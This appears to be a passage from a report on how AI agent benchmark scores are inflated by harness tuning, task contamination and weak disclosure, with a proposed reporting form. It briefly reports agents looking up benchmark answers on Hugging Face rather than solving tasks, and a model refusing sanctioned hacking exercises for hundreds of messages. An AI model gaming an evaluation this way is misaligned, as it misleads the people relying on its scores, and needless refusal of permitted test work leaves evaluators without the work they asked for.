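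Lin and colleagues provide better evidence by running the finished harness with other models. Three models from other companies gained 5.1, 6.3 and 10.1 points, and GPT-5.4, the model used in the search, gained 2.3 points at each of two other effort levels. Lin and colleagues didn't use these runs to select the harness, so luck in the selection can't explain the gains. But the runs used the same 89 tasks, so they don't show whether the harness is better in general or only fits those tasks.

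On SWE-bench Verified, the tuned harness scored 75.6% and the starting version 75.2%, a difference of two tasks in 500, and the tuned harness used 12% fewer tokens. Lin and colleagues conclude that AHE learned general engineering experience instead of tricks for one benchmark. The token savings support that conclusion slightly, but the scores hardly support it. The result doesn't prove overfitting either, because a harness tuned for command-line work might help with other command-line tasks without helping with bug fixes.

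In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) divided Terminal-Bench 2.1 into 45 tasks for searching for better harnesses, 10 for choosing the best one and 34 for the final score. On the final tasks, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose 1.2 points, GPT-5.4's did not change and GPT-5.4 mini's fell 1.4 points. The three models' average was 63.2% both before and after the search.

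They interpret this as severe overfitting, but the experiment is too weak to support that conclusion. They allowed five rounds instead of ten and switched off a component that looks for ideas in outside sources, because it can import harnesses that someone has already tuned for the benchmark. With 34 tasks, two runs and three models, the uncertainty in the average gain is also around 7 points either way if the noise is as assumed above, so the experiment could have missed a true gain of 5 points. Still, nobody has yet shown that AHE's gain on Terminal-Bench carries over to held-out tasks.

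Wang, Zhu and colleagues also asked whether the computation would have been better used for extra attempts. Without access to the benchmark's tests, the initial harness averaged 68.2% and the evolved one 67.4%. When the model made five attempts with the initial harness and chose among them, it scored 72.3%. This comparison is somewhat unfair to tuning, because a company pays for tuning once but pays for extra attempts on every task. This difference in cost would matter for a product with millions of users, but only if the tuned harness was better.

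Tuning worked much better on long games with detailed feedback. On the 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 43.3% with a fixed harness and 77.5% when it could rewrite its own memory, skills and tools while playing. Both versions were limited to 2,000 actions. This tuning is part of the attempt, and the agent starts over with each game. The 77.5% is a fair measure of a product that adapts in the same way, as long as the token count reported with it includes the rewriting.

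### What to disclose about tuning

A good disclosure can fit in one paragraph. *HERO* (2026), which compares methods for improving generated programs, has a paragraph on its rerun of Meta-Harness that gives the number of examples used for diagnosis (50 or 100, depending on the benchmark), the number of new harnesses per iteration (three), and the number of iterations (4 to 11). It also states that the search stopped when it had used up a fixed budget of runs, that the final harness was the one that scored best on the tuning examples, and that the search had no access to the evaluation examples.

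A company announcement should cover the same ground:

- **Versions and full runs.** How many versions the team tried, how many times it ran the whole benchmark, and the score of each full run. Partial runs count too if they influenced what the team kept.
- **Tuning tasks.** Which tasks the engineers or the tuning agent could read, and which ones they used to choose the winner.
- **Compute and staff time.** For example, "1,780 agent runs and six engineer-weeks". A customer whose tasks differ from the benchmark may have to spend something similar.
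- **Stopping rule.** Whether the team set the number of iterations in advance or stopped when it liked the score. A team that stops as soon as it passes a rival is likely to have stopped on a lucky run.
- **Scores after tuning.** The starting and final versions on held-out tasks, with the number of times the team had looked at those tasks before, and fresh runs of the final version on the tuning tasks.

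If the announcement compares the system with a rival, it should also state how much tuning the rival received. If there are no held-out tasks, the company can still publish the fresh runs and state that the system was tuned on the benchmark.

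## Access to the evaluation tasks

Held-out tasks protect against overfitting only if they stay out of the system's reach. Contamination can come through the training data, the system's builders, the web, the test machine or a company's ties to the benchmark.

### Five routes

| Route | Effect on the score | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The model recalls fixes or answers it has read, which helps most on old public tasks | Ask the model to reproduce the tasks; compare scores on tasks from before and after its training cut-off |
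| Builders who read the tasks | The harness contains rules that work on these tasks and may fail on others | Read the code; run the system on tasks its builders haven't seen |
| Web search during the test | The agent looks up an answer it was supposed to work out | Search the trajectories for visits to the benchmark; repeat the test without web access |
| Leftovers in the test environment | The agent finds the answer in a file or in the project's later history | Inspect the environment beforehand; rerun suspicious tasks in a cleaned copy |
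| Ownership or funding | A company can study the answers and test its models on the tasks as often as it likes | Compare scores on the tasks the company has and the tasks it doesn't |

Builders can distort a score more than training data does, because an engineer can write a task's solution into the harness, while a model may not remember a task it has read. According to *AI Agents That Matter*, a lookup table of answers could score 100% on many agent benchmarks. The paper also describes a milder case, STeP, which in 2024 was the top agent on WebArena, a set of 812 tasks on copies of real websites. Several tasks involve opening a Reddit user's profile, so STeP has a rule that adds "/user/" and the name to the site's address. The rule fails if the site changes the format of its addresses. Fixed routines suited the research goal of STeP's builders, but a company choosing a web agent by STeP's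 score of 35.8% would probably have expected too much of it on other sites.

Web search is harder to judge because it is often a legitimate part of the job. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* found agents searching for the benchmark on Hugging Face, a site that hosts data sets, instead of solving the task, which is clearly contamination. A case from FrontierMath, Epoch AI's benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, is less clear. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved a problem no model had solved before, apparently after finding a 2011 preprint, unknown to the problem's author, that let it skip much of the work. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* says the rules allow models to look up papers, so the answer counts, but it is weaker evidence of mathematical reasoning than the author intended.

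### What models remembered of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI gave two reasons in February 2026 for no longer reporting SWE-bench Verified scores: faulty tests and contamination.

Software engineers checked the tests for the 138 of 500 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 runs. They found serious problems in 82 of these tasks (59.4%). In 49 of the 82, the tests required details that the issue didn't specify. One set of tests imports a function called `get_annotation`, a name that never appears in the issue, so a correct fix fails if it doesn't use that name. In another 26 tasks, the tests checked for features nobody had asked for.

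Those 82 tasks make up 16.4% of the benchmark, so a system that solved every other task and none of these would score 83.6%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, which left little room for honest improvement.

Faulty tests can also reveal contamination, because a model that passes one may have used information missing from the issue. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required a parameter called `edit_only`, and the model's reasoning included the fact that Django, the software it was fixing, had added this parameter around version 4.1 or 4.2. This could have come from Django's release notes rather than the benchmark, but either way it wasn't in the task.

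OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every task. GPT-5 had the answers and 15 turns to try different ways of getting the models to produce them. When a model seemed to remember a lot, another model checked that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much. For some tasks, all three models could reproduce the human fix or exact details of the problem description. Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a task's ID.

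If a model can recite a fix, that proves exposure but doesn't measure how many points the exposure added. OpenAI found that models were more likely to solve tasks they had seen, but gave no figure. A model might also benefit from a fix it can't recite, so a failure to recite fixes wouldn't prove that a benchmark is uncontaminated.

OpenAI found less contamination, but still some, in SWE-bench Pro, the benchmark it recommended instead. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) points to footnotes in two companies' announcements. In the one for GPT-5.5, OpenAI notes evidence of memorisation next to the SWE-bench Pro score. In the one for Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic says its memorisation screens flagged some problems. Ganhotra wants companies to publish a second score whenever part of a benchmark is cleaner than the rest. A company that has already flagged the suspicious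 tasks can do this with almost no extra work.

### A test on new material

The best protection against memorisation is to use tasks that didn't exist when the model was trained. OpenAI did this for ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a known software vulnerability into a working attack. OpenAI was concerned that models had been exposed to the older vulnerabilities, so it built a second version from 20 serious flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript, all from June to August 2026.

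| Model | ExploitBench | June–August 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 100.0% | 39.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 78.5% | 5.5% |

The new tasks may be harder, so contamination may not explain all of Astra's 61-point drop. OpenAI warns that some of the 20 flaws may not allow the kind of attack the benchmark requires, so 100% may be out of reach. If five did not, for example, the highest possible score would be 75%, and Astra would have achieved about half of that. The test's limit of 300 turns also lowered Sol's score, which rose to 11.5% when the model hit fewer limits. Chance is a smaller factor, because the standard error with 20 tasks is about 11 points, far too little to explain the drop.

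Separating exposure from difficulty requires a test-taker who has seen neither set of flaws. If security experts who didn't know any of the flaws also found the older ones much easier, difficulty would explain part of the gap. A model trained before the older flaws became public could be tested instead, but it might be too weak to exploit any of them.

Whatever caused the drop, 39.0% is the better estimate of how Astra handles new vulnerabilities. Astra still led Sol, by 27.5 points even against Sol's higher figure. During the test, Astra also found and used two previously unknown vulnerabilities, which it can't have memorised.

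### Public, semi-private and fully private sets

New tasks stay new only until the next models train on them, so some benchmarks keep tasks hidden. ARC-AGI-3, the set of puzzle games from the section on harnesses, has three sets:

| Set | Games | Who can see them | What a high score can establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 25 | Everyone | The system can complete these games, possibly with a lot of help from its builders |
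| Semi-private | 55 | ARC Prize, and the model provider's servers during a test | The system can handle games its builders haven't seen, unless some have leaked |
| Fully private | 55 | ARC Prize and a few trusted partners | The same, with the lowest risk of a leak |

The semi-private set exists because testing a closed model means sending the games to its provider. ARC Prize requires providers to agree not to retain this data, and it keeps web search off so that the games don't leak through search queries. It also compares public and semi-private scores over time, since a shrinking gap can be a sign of leaks. This check becomes less useful as models improve, because the gap also closes when both scores approach 100%.

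ARC Prize says in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that its official leaderboard will never include scores on the public games. To show why, it released a program that scores 100% on those games by replaying moves recorded from human players.

Developers can train a model for hidden tasks if those tasks closely resemble public ones. ARC Prize believes this weakened its two earlier benchmarks, which consist of coloured grid puzzles. A developer can have a model generate puzzles like the public ones, check the solutions by program and train on millions of them. The model then needs less reasoning to solve the hidden puzzles, even though it wasn't trained on them. As evidence, ARC Prize cites a test in which Gemini 3 Deep Think matched numbers to the benchmark's colours, although the prompt mentioned neither the colours nor the benchmark. This suggests that the model's training data included many such puzzles,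 but not that it included the hidden ones. ARC Prize therefore made ARC-AGI-3's private games deliberately different from the public ones.

ARC Prize's documents conflict about which games are harder. Its paper describes the public games as easier than the private ones, but in its current testing policy ARC Prize says the public games are harder than the semi-private ones and expects semi-private scores to be higher. Readers therefore can't convert a public score into a semi-private one by assuming that one set is easier.

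### Matching the held-out tasks to the claim

How different the held-out tasks need to be depends on what the company claims. *AI Agents That Matter* distinguishes four levels of generality and counts how many of 17 agent benchmarks had suitable held-out tasks in 2024:

| Level | Example of a claim | What to hold out | Benchmarks that did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution-specific | The agent solves US school mathematics problems | New problems of the same kind | 1 of 1 |
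| Task-specific | The agent books flights, even if the website changes | Cases unlike those the builders saw, such as a redesigned site | 3 of 6 |
| Domain-general | The agent can do any task on the web | Entirely new tasks | 1 of 8 |
| General-purpose | The agent can browse the web and control robots | Entire domains | 0 of 2 |

Only five of the 17 benchmarks met the standard, even counting those that only planned to add suitable tasks. WebArena falls short because its websites never change, so it can't test whether an agent can handle a redesign. It also has no held-out tasks to support a claim about the web in general.

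### NVIDIA's 100% on ARC-AGI-3

In August 2026, NVIDIA announced that its agent system AVO had reached 100% on ARC-AGI-3 using Claude Opus 5. The announcement's subtitle says the project "elevates Claude Opus 5 from a 30% model baseline to 100%". The 30% figure comes from ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). Strands Agents, which makes an open-source toolkit for building agents, later compared its own result with that figure in *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3*.

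| | ARC Prize | NVIDIA | Strands Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score with Opus 5 | 30.16% | 100.00% | 99.95% |
| Games | 55 semi-private | 25 public | Set not named; 25 games |
| Harness | Minimal, no tools | AVO, with long-term memory and a supervisor that redirects the agent when it gets stuck | Shell, file tools and a searchable log of the game |
| Reasoning effort | High | Different, but not specified | Not stated |

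ARC Prize doesn't name the task set or the harness next to Opus 5's score of 30.16%. Its policy is to use the semi-private set for verified scores. The score almost certainly comes from the Standard harness, because ARC Prize announced the more generous Provider Adapter only in September, with Astra's results. ARC Prize tested Opus 5 only at high effort because it had little time, so the score may not be the model's best.

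The games, the harness and the reasoning effort all differ between the 30% and 100% scores, so the 70-point gap can't be credited to AVO. NVIDIA acknowledges in the body of its announcement that the two figures don't measure AVO's contribution and that the result isn't for the semi-private or private games. Readers who stop at the subtitle will get the opposite impression. NVIDIA later revised the wording to distinguish the sets more clearly.

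The result is still impressive on the public games. AVO completed all 183 levels, and its score of 100 means it used roughly as many moves as ARC Prize's human baseline. But another harness, VISTA, had already completed all 183 levels with Opus 5, and NVIDIA borrowed parts of VISTA's interface. AVO's builders therefore had access to both the games and a design that worked on them. NVIDIA doesn't disclose how often its engineers ran the games before the final attempt.

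NVIDIA also calls AVO a general-purpose system, the most demanding of the four levels. The claim has some support, because NVIDIA first built AVO for a very different task, speeding up software for graphics chips. But the engineers had the public set available when they adapted the system to the games, so the games weren't a held-out domain.

An early ARC Prize experiment shows why performance on other games is uncertain. Researchers built harnesses around three public games and then tried them on the rest. On a variant of one of these other games, a harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1%. On another, the score stayed at 0.0%, so the harnesses helped on some new games but not others. AVO might do very well on the semi-private set, as Astra did with the Provider Adapter, but NVIDIA's result doesn't show whether it would. A fair test would run Opus 5 in both AVO and the Standard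 harness, on the same semi-private games and at the same reasoning effort.

Strands Agents' claim has the same problem and is less clearly labelled. The announcement presents the difference between 30.16% and 99.95% as evidence of how much a harness adds, but does not name the set of games. It was probably the public set, though the only clue is a passing mention of 25 games. The announcement also describes the harness as the one developers use in their products, but the published code includes tools and an action format from PRO-LONG, a harness that ARC Prize describes as an early partner in probing ARC-AGI-3 for weaknesses.

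Strands Agents published its code, which makes the claim easier to check. ARC Prize sometimes runs open-source systems on the semi-private games. For ARC-AGI-3, it accepts a result if the public and semi-private scores are within 15 points of each other.

### Who owned FrontierMath

Epoch AI kept FrontierMath's problems unpublished so that companies couldn't train on them. On 20 December 2024, OpenAI announced a score of about 25% for its o3 model. Around the same time, a new version of the benchmark's paper acknowledged OpenAI's support, which earlier versions hadn't mentioned. In January 2025, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, revealed that many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known about the funding. Meyer (2025) soon covered the dispute for the business press in *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’*.

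Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then explained that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems and had access to them and their solutions. The exception was a set of 50 that Epoch AI was still finalising, for which OpenAI would receive only the problems. Epoch AI had needed OpenAI's permission to reveal that OpenAI was involved. In a reply to the LessWrong post, an Epoch AI employee called the lack of transparency a mistake and reported a verbal agreement that OpenAI wouldn't train on the material.

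Epoch AI's lead mathematician thought o3's score was genuine but couldn't vouch for it until there was a held-out set to test the model on. So when OpenAI announced the score, nobody outside the company could check whether access to the tasks had raised it.

A company that promises not to train on the problems still keeps some advantage. Several commenters pointed out that it can use the problems to compare versions of a model during development. This is a form of tuning that OpenAI's competitors couldn't do with these problems.

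Epoch AI has since used held-out problems to look for such an advantage. These are GPT-5.4 Pro's results from 2026, where Tier 4 is a smaller set of especially hard problems:

| | OpenAI has the solutions | Held out |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 problems | 42% of 53 |
| Tier 4 | 25% of 28 | 55% of 20 |

The first row has the pattern contamination would produce and the second has the reverse, but neither difference is statistically significant. With only 53 held-out problems, the difference in the first row has a standard error of about 7.5 points, so a real 10-point advantage would usually go undetected. OpenAI also has the text of all the problems in Tiers 1–3, so the comparison for those tiers tests only whether having the solutions helps.

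A small held-out set can be much more informative when the score is very high. OpenAI reports 97.6% for Astra on the corrected version of Tier 4, which fits solving 40 of its 41 private problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* records that the revision removed seven problems, so at least 13 of the 20 held-out problems remain. If Epoch AI hasn't since shared those with OpenAI, Astra missed at most one of them, and OpenAI's access to the other problems can't explain its score.

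Epoch AI now states on the benchmark's page that OpenAI funded it and has exclusive access to part of it.

### What to disclose about access

- **Task set.** Its name and whether it is public, next to the score. "100% on the 25 public games" would have prevented most of the confusion about AVO.
- **Who saw the tasks.** Which staff, contractors or tuning agents had access to the tasks or answers, and from what date. This includes the designers of any borrowed harness.
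- **Training cut-off.** The date of the newest training data, including data from later rounds of training, and the date the tasks became public. If the company checked for memorisation, it should publish the method and the score without the flagged tasks.
- **Web access.** Whether the agent could search the web, which sites the company blocked, and how many trajectories reached the benchmark or its answers.
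- **Financial ties.** Whether the company funded, commissioned or owns any of the benchmark, and what access this gave it. Readers need this information when the score appears, not a month later.
- **Fresh tasks.** A score on tasks that are newer than the training data or that an outside organisation has kept hidden, with any known differences in difficulty.

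## What reports disclose, and who checks them

Benchmark reports often leave out the details recommended in the sections above. In May 2026, Moghadasi and Ghaderi measured how often this happens by auditing twelve well-known papers that introduced benchmarks. Eight of the benchmarks test agents, including SWE-bench, WebArena and AgentBench. The other four (HumanEval, MMLU, GSM8K and MBPP) are older sets of questions or short programming problems.

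### An audit of twelve papers

An auditor read each paper and its public code repository, then scored the paper 0, 0.5 or 1 in each of five fields. A paper's overall score is the average of its scores in the fields that apply to it.

| Field | What earns full marks | Agent benchmarks | Older benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark identity | Version, number of tasks, version of the grader | 0.56 | 1.00 |
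| Harness | Name and version, prompt, tools, stopping rule, exact copy of the test environment | 0.44 | Not applicable |
| Model settings | Sampling method and attempts per task | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Cost | Tokens, dollars or running time | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Failures | Named types of failure, with counts | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| Average | | 0.38 | 0.66 |

None of the eight agent papers reported the tokens, dollars or time its test runs used. AgentBench came closest by giving an approximate number of model calls, but this earned no credit.

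No agent paper got full marks for its harness either, partly because the rule is strict. Benchmark designers usually package a test environment as a Docker image, which contains all the software a task needs. A digest is a fingerprint computed from the image's contents, so it always identifies the same image, whereas a label such as "latest" may point to a different one next year. None of the eight agent papers published a digest, but seven described their harness in some form and got half marks.

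In Moghadasi and Ghaderi's marks, the gap between agent papers and older ones comes mostly from cost and benchmark identity. They suggest that the harness field pulls the agent papers' average down, but without that field the average would fall slightly, from 0.38 to 0.36.

One auditor did all the marking in a single pass, and the marks aren't fully consistent. The SWE-bench paper got half marks for its model settings because it didn't name the software that ran its open-weight model, but AgentBench left out the same detail and got full marks. For two other papers, the auditor worked from the abstract and the repository because the online text failed to load. These problems barely affect the averages, since changing one mark by half a point moves the agent average by about 0.01.

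The choice of papers is a bigger limitation. A paper that introduces a benchmark may test a few models only as examples, and the SWE-bench paper got no marks for its harness because it tested models without one. The audit shows that benchmark designers disclose little about their own runs, but company announcements may disclose more or less.

### Wider audits

*Evaluation Cards* covers far more results, about 102,000 for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. It combined public databases and leaderboards, then checked whether each record included a few basic settings needed to repeat the test. Of 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, 96.5% lacked at least one of these settings. On agent benchmarks, every record lacked the evaluation's plan and its limits.

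Developers' own reports disclosed the least. For 180 pairings of model and benchmark, the database had a score from the developer and one from an outside organisation. The outside organisations' records contained 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and the developers' records contained none.

These figures cover only what the databases record. If a company gave its token limit in a PDF and nobody copied it into the database, the audit counted it as missing. The true rate of omission is therefore probably lower than 96.5%, but readers who rely on the databases still don't get the missing settings. Outside evaluators often use software that exports results in a format compatible with the databases, which may explain part of their advantage.

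In *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) examined 24 systems that carry out scientific research with some independence. Code was available for 83% of them, but the random seeds or run records needed to reproduce a result were available for only 38%. Readers can learn from the code what a system can do, but they can't tell from it which run produced the published score.

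There is less evidence on company announcements. McFadyen and colleagues included some among the 61 sources they checked (described in the section on attempts), and about half of the 61 left out the number of runs or submissions.

Some announcements also cite benchmarks that no outsider can inspect. Ganhotra gives examples from OpenAI, Anthropic and the coding company Cursor. OpenAI announced that GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% on "Expert-SWE (Internal)", up from 68.5% for GPT-5.4, without describing the tasks or testing any rival. Outsiders couldn't repeat that test even with a full list of settings. Ganhotra wants every score, including those on internal benchmarks, to come with an audit trail covering how people reviewed the tasks, which unstated requirements the tests contain, and what the company did about leaks.

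Disclosure about a benchmark's faults can be incomplete too. According to Ganhotra, OpenAI didn't publish its verdict on each task after auditing SWE-bench Pro, so outsiders can't recalculate old scores using only the sound tasks.

### What reporting standards cover

Several groups have proposed standard forms for reporting evaluations. Moghadasi and Ghaderi offer a template that software can fill in after each run. Zhang, Xu and colleagues divide their harness card into seven layers: execution, tools, context, scheduling, observability (what the system logs), verification, and governance (what the agent may do without permission). *Evaluation Cards* builds on Every Eval Ever, a shared file format for results from different evaluation tools.

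Governments have also published guidance. *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, sets out advice for outside evaluators from a group of nine countries and the EU. These standards differ in how they treat depth, tokens, tuning and task access:

| Standard | Decomposition depth | Tokens and cost | Tuning | Task access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
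| Moghadasi and Ghaderi's template | No field | Input and output tokens, tool calls, time, dollars | No field | No field |
| Zhang, Xu and colleagues' harness card | Rules for delegating work | Limits on steps, time and context, but not tokens used | No field | Network access during the run |
| *Evaluation Cards* | General fields for an agent run's plan and limits | Output token limit | Mostly left to separate records, such as a plan registered in advance | Held-out tasks and contamination, in its wider framework |
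| International Network's guidance | Agent tests are outside its scope | Advice on controlling costs | Every change to the test procedure, with the reason and effect | Advice to consider contamination when choosing a benchmark |

Most of these standards omit how many versions of the system a company tried, who had seen the tasks, and how deeply the system split each task. The International Network's guidance comes closest to covering tuning, but it applies to an outside evaluator adjusting prompts or marking rules, not to the months a company may have spent tuning its agent beforehand.

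The forms probably omit tuning and task access because they describe a single run. Software can count tokens while an agent works, but tuning happens earlier, often on other machines, and someone has to record it. Depth would be easier to add, since a harness can log every call it makes to a subagent.

A completed form can also be uninformative. Zhang, Xu and colleagues' card requires a list of tools, but their own short example gives only "Task-relevant tools; minimal schema; structured errors". A reader can't tell whether the agent could search the web.

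NIST released draft guidance, AI 800-2, in January 2026 and described it in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The guidance is voluntary and applies to both language models and agents. Its three parts cover setting goals and choosing benchmarks, running evaluations, and analysing and reporting results. Comments closed on 31 March, and no final version seems to have appeared by early December. In November, the NIST centre that produced this draft published another on how much AI improves people's ability to do a task, and announced it in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

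The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models sets broader requirements. According to the International Network, its safety and security chapter requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity (the result reflects the model and not a fault in the test), external validity (the result holds outside the test) and reproducibility (others can obtain the result again). Nobody can reproduce an agent's score without knowing the harness, limits and grader, so the code implies many of the disclosures recommended here. But a company could give those details to a regulator and leave them out of its announcement.

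### What independent checks can verify

Outside checks are rare. In the *Evaluation Cards* data, 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had results from only one source. In 52% of the 181 comparisons between different organisations' results on the same metric, the results differed by more than the audit's 5% threshold. Some of those differences may be noise, because the threshold doesn't account for sampling error.

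**ARC Prize** runs the tests itself. When it launched its verification programme, it said that companies' own scores often came from different tasks and prompts. Under its current policy, it tests models on hidden tasks, publishes each model's configuration, and calculates costs from list prices. It can therefore confirm that a system achieved a score on tasks its builders shouldn't have seen, in a known harness and at a known cost. It can't tell how often a company tuned on the public games or what its training data contained. It also runs each test only once, so it can't measure how much scores vary between runs.

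AI labs are among ARC Prize's donors, which is a conflict of interest. To limit it, ARC Prize publishes the names of its donors and excludes staff from decisions about any lab in which they have a personal interest. It promises to publish results within 30 days of a model's release and does not let sponsors delay them. An academic panel reviews the policy but not each result.

ARC Prize's policy caps spending at $10,000 for each run on the semi-private tasks, but all twelve GPT-6 Astra results in the section on harnesses cost more than that, and the most expensive cost almost $50,000. Unless those costs include other tests, ARC Prize made an exception that its policy doesn't mention.

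**HAL** runs many models in shared harnesses and publishes the records, so outsiders can check HAL as well as the models. Liu used those records to find the grading and cost errors described in the section on noise. But a run in a shared harness can't confirm a score that a company obtained in its own private harness.

**Published trajectories** let outsiders regrade attempts, count tokens and look for leaked answers without paying for new runs. Liu used them to regrade τ²-bench results. But a company that submits its own trajectories also chooses which run to submit, and outsiders can't tell from a good run's trajectories whether the company left out worse runs.

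Run records can also change how a score should be interpreted. UK AISI examined 6,390 attempts by nine unnamed models at 71 hacking exercises. One model refused to work in at least 30% of its attempts, repeating variants of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that" for hundreds of messages. A reader who saw only the pass rate would have concluded that the model lacked the skill. Two other models used few reasoning tokens even though AISI had set their reasoning to high, so a report that gave only the setting would have been accurate but misleading.

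**Artificial Analysis**, a company that tests many models on the same benchmarks, combines several results into one index. The index gives readers a comparison that doesn't come from the models' developers, but a combined score can hide what the company tested. *Evaluation Cards* traces a GPT-5 score of 0.994 on "MATH" to an Artificial Analysis result on MATH-500, a subset of the full benchmark.

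NIST started a programme called AI Technology Evaluation in July 2026. It grades models on data that isn't available elsewhere (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). This should prevent memorisation. The programme will begin with models that interpret images and text, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. A buyer of coding agents therefore can't use it yet.

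### A one-page report form

The form below lists the disclosures from the previous sections, filled in for an invented agent, Heron, on an invented benchmark, CommandSet. The middle column has the minimum that every announcement should link to. The right-hand column has additions that need extra runs, extra analysis or the release of more material.

| Item | Minimum | Desirable |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 60.0% on all 89 public tasks of CommandSet 2.1 | The result of every attempt at every task |
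| Model | M-4, version of 14 October 2026; high reasoning effort, chosen before testing; runs on 1–3 December | Medium effort: 57% |
| Harness | Heron 1.8; shell and file editor; 200,000-token context; summarises older text; keeps private reasoning; retries a failed tool call twice; stops when the agent submits or reaches a limit | Published code and prompts; 56% in a common harness |
| Decomposition | Maximum depth 3, median 1; up to 8 workers; the model plans each task; no hints for this benchmark | Single agent with the same token limit: 55%; difference of 5 points, 95% interval −1 to +11 |
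| Tokens | Limit of 10 million per task; mean of 2.4 million, including 2.2 million cached reads and all subagents; 7% of attempts hit the limit | Score with a limit of 1 million: 42% |
| Cost and time | $3.00 per attempt and $5.00 per solved task at list prices on 1 December; mean of 22 minutes | Separate counts for each kind of token |
| Attempts | Five runs; one attempt and one submission per task in each; the score is the mean; no feedback from the grader | Solved in all five runs: 26 of 89 tasks (29%) |
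| Noise | Runs of 55.1%, 65.2%, 60.7%, 57.3% and 61.8%; standard error of 3.7 points for new tasks of the same kind | Method and code for the standard error |
| Tuning | 20 versions, each run once on these 89 tasks; best tuning score 68.5%; the five runs above are new; number of versions fixed in advance | 40 held-out tasks, used once: 50% for the first version, 55% for the final one |
| Task access | Engineers read all 89 tasks; tasks public since May 2026; training data ends in March 2026; no web access; no financial ties to the benchmark | Method and results of a memorisation check |
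| Machines and grader | 4 processor cores and 8 GB of memory guaranteed; container stopped at 24 GB; three-hour limit; grader 2.1.0; all 445 attempts graded | Failures by type: 138 wrong results, 31 token limits, 9 time limits |
| Outside check | None | Trajectories published, or the name of an auditor and what it checked |

The tuning row shows why the form is worth filling in. Heron's team could have announced 68.5%, but the same version averaged 60.0% in new runs. The 55% on held-out tasks is more relevant to a buyer with different tasks. In the decomposition row, the interval includes zero, so the benefit of using several agents remains unproven.

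Some desirable items become necessary when a company makes a stronger claim. For example, a company that credits its gain to teamwork between agents must also report the single-agent result. A company that claims to beat a rival should fill in the same rows for the rival.

### Objections to disclosure

**Trade secrets.** Zhang, Xu and colleagues point out that companies have strong commercial reasons to make their harnesses different from competitors'. A rival could learn from a full harness card how a system retrieves old text, checks its work and recovers from errors. The form's minimum column reveals much less. Nobody could rebuild Heron from knowing that its team tried 20 versions, used 2.4 million tokens per task and ran the benchmark five times.

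Prompts are more sensitive, so Moghadasi and Ghaderi's template lets a company publish a hash instead, which is a short code computed from the prompt's exact text. The hash doesn't reveal the prompt, but if the company later shows the prompt to an auditor, the auditor can confirm that it matches the hash. Readers still don't learn whether the prompt contains instructions written for the benchmark, so the company has to state that separately.

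Most of the minimum column describes runs the company has already made, so the main cost is keeping records. Repeated runs and the controls in the right-hand column can be expensive. Zhang, Xu and colleagues spent about $216 on the final runs for their grid of three models and three harnesses, but one more GPT-6 Astra run in ARC Prize's Standard harness could cost over a hundred times as much. A company that can't afford a full control can run it on a random sample of the tasks and report the wider error bars, or drop the claim that requires the control.

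**Leaking the test.** A trajectory normally contains the task and may contain the answer, so publishing it can contaminate later tests. ARC Prize publishes replays of models playing ARC-AGI-3, but a replay of a hidden game would show future competitors how the game works. This is a good reason to withhold trajectories for hidden tasks, but a much weaker one for public tasks.

Companies can still publish statistics from hidden-task logs, such as token counts, types of failure and the share of attempts that hit a limit. UK AISI did this with its private hacking exercises, publishing refusal rates, message counts and two example prompts while keeping the rest of the tasks private. It also concealed the models' names, which a company announcing a score has no reason to do. Once a benchmark's owners retire it, they can release the full logs.

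A small university team may have no one to spend a week on paperwork. *Evaluation Cards* notes that past documentation schemes, which required people to fill in forms by hand, never became widespread. Its system extracts what it can from existing records and accepts partly completed cards. Moghadasi and Ghaderi found omissions but no false statements in the papers they audited, so they also favour automatic recording over stricter peer review. For each of two open-source agent systems, they supply about 30 lines of code that write out the template after every run.

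Automatic recording won't help a team disclose its tuning unless the team logs every benchmark run from the start. A team that hasn't done this can write "not recorded", so that readers at least know the score may be inflated. A small team should also be free to report a single run, as long as it says so and gives the standard error.

Getting a score verified is harder. ARC Prize's verified leaderboard mainly covers commercial models from companies with revenue above $10 million a month. Others can apply only with fully open-source systems, which must run from a single notebook within 12 hours. Each run may use up to $10,000 of computing and paid services, but ARC Prize reimburses at most $2,500 for a new verified high score. Many small teams will have to rely on publishing their code and trajectories instead.

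### Confidential audits

A company could show its prompts, code and complete run history to an auditor who agrees to keep them secret. The auditor could rerun the system, check the announced number of versions against the run history, and search the harness for rules that fit only the benchmark's tasks. ARC Prize already reviews the code of community systems before verifying them, but it requires that code to be public, so its process doesn't protect trade secrets.

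An audit of this kind can confirm that a system achieves its score. It provides weaker evidence about tuning, because an auditor can't easily prove that the company made no runs on another account. Billing records from the model provider would help a little, but a company that runs its own models can produce its own records.

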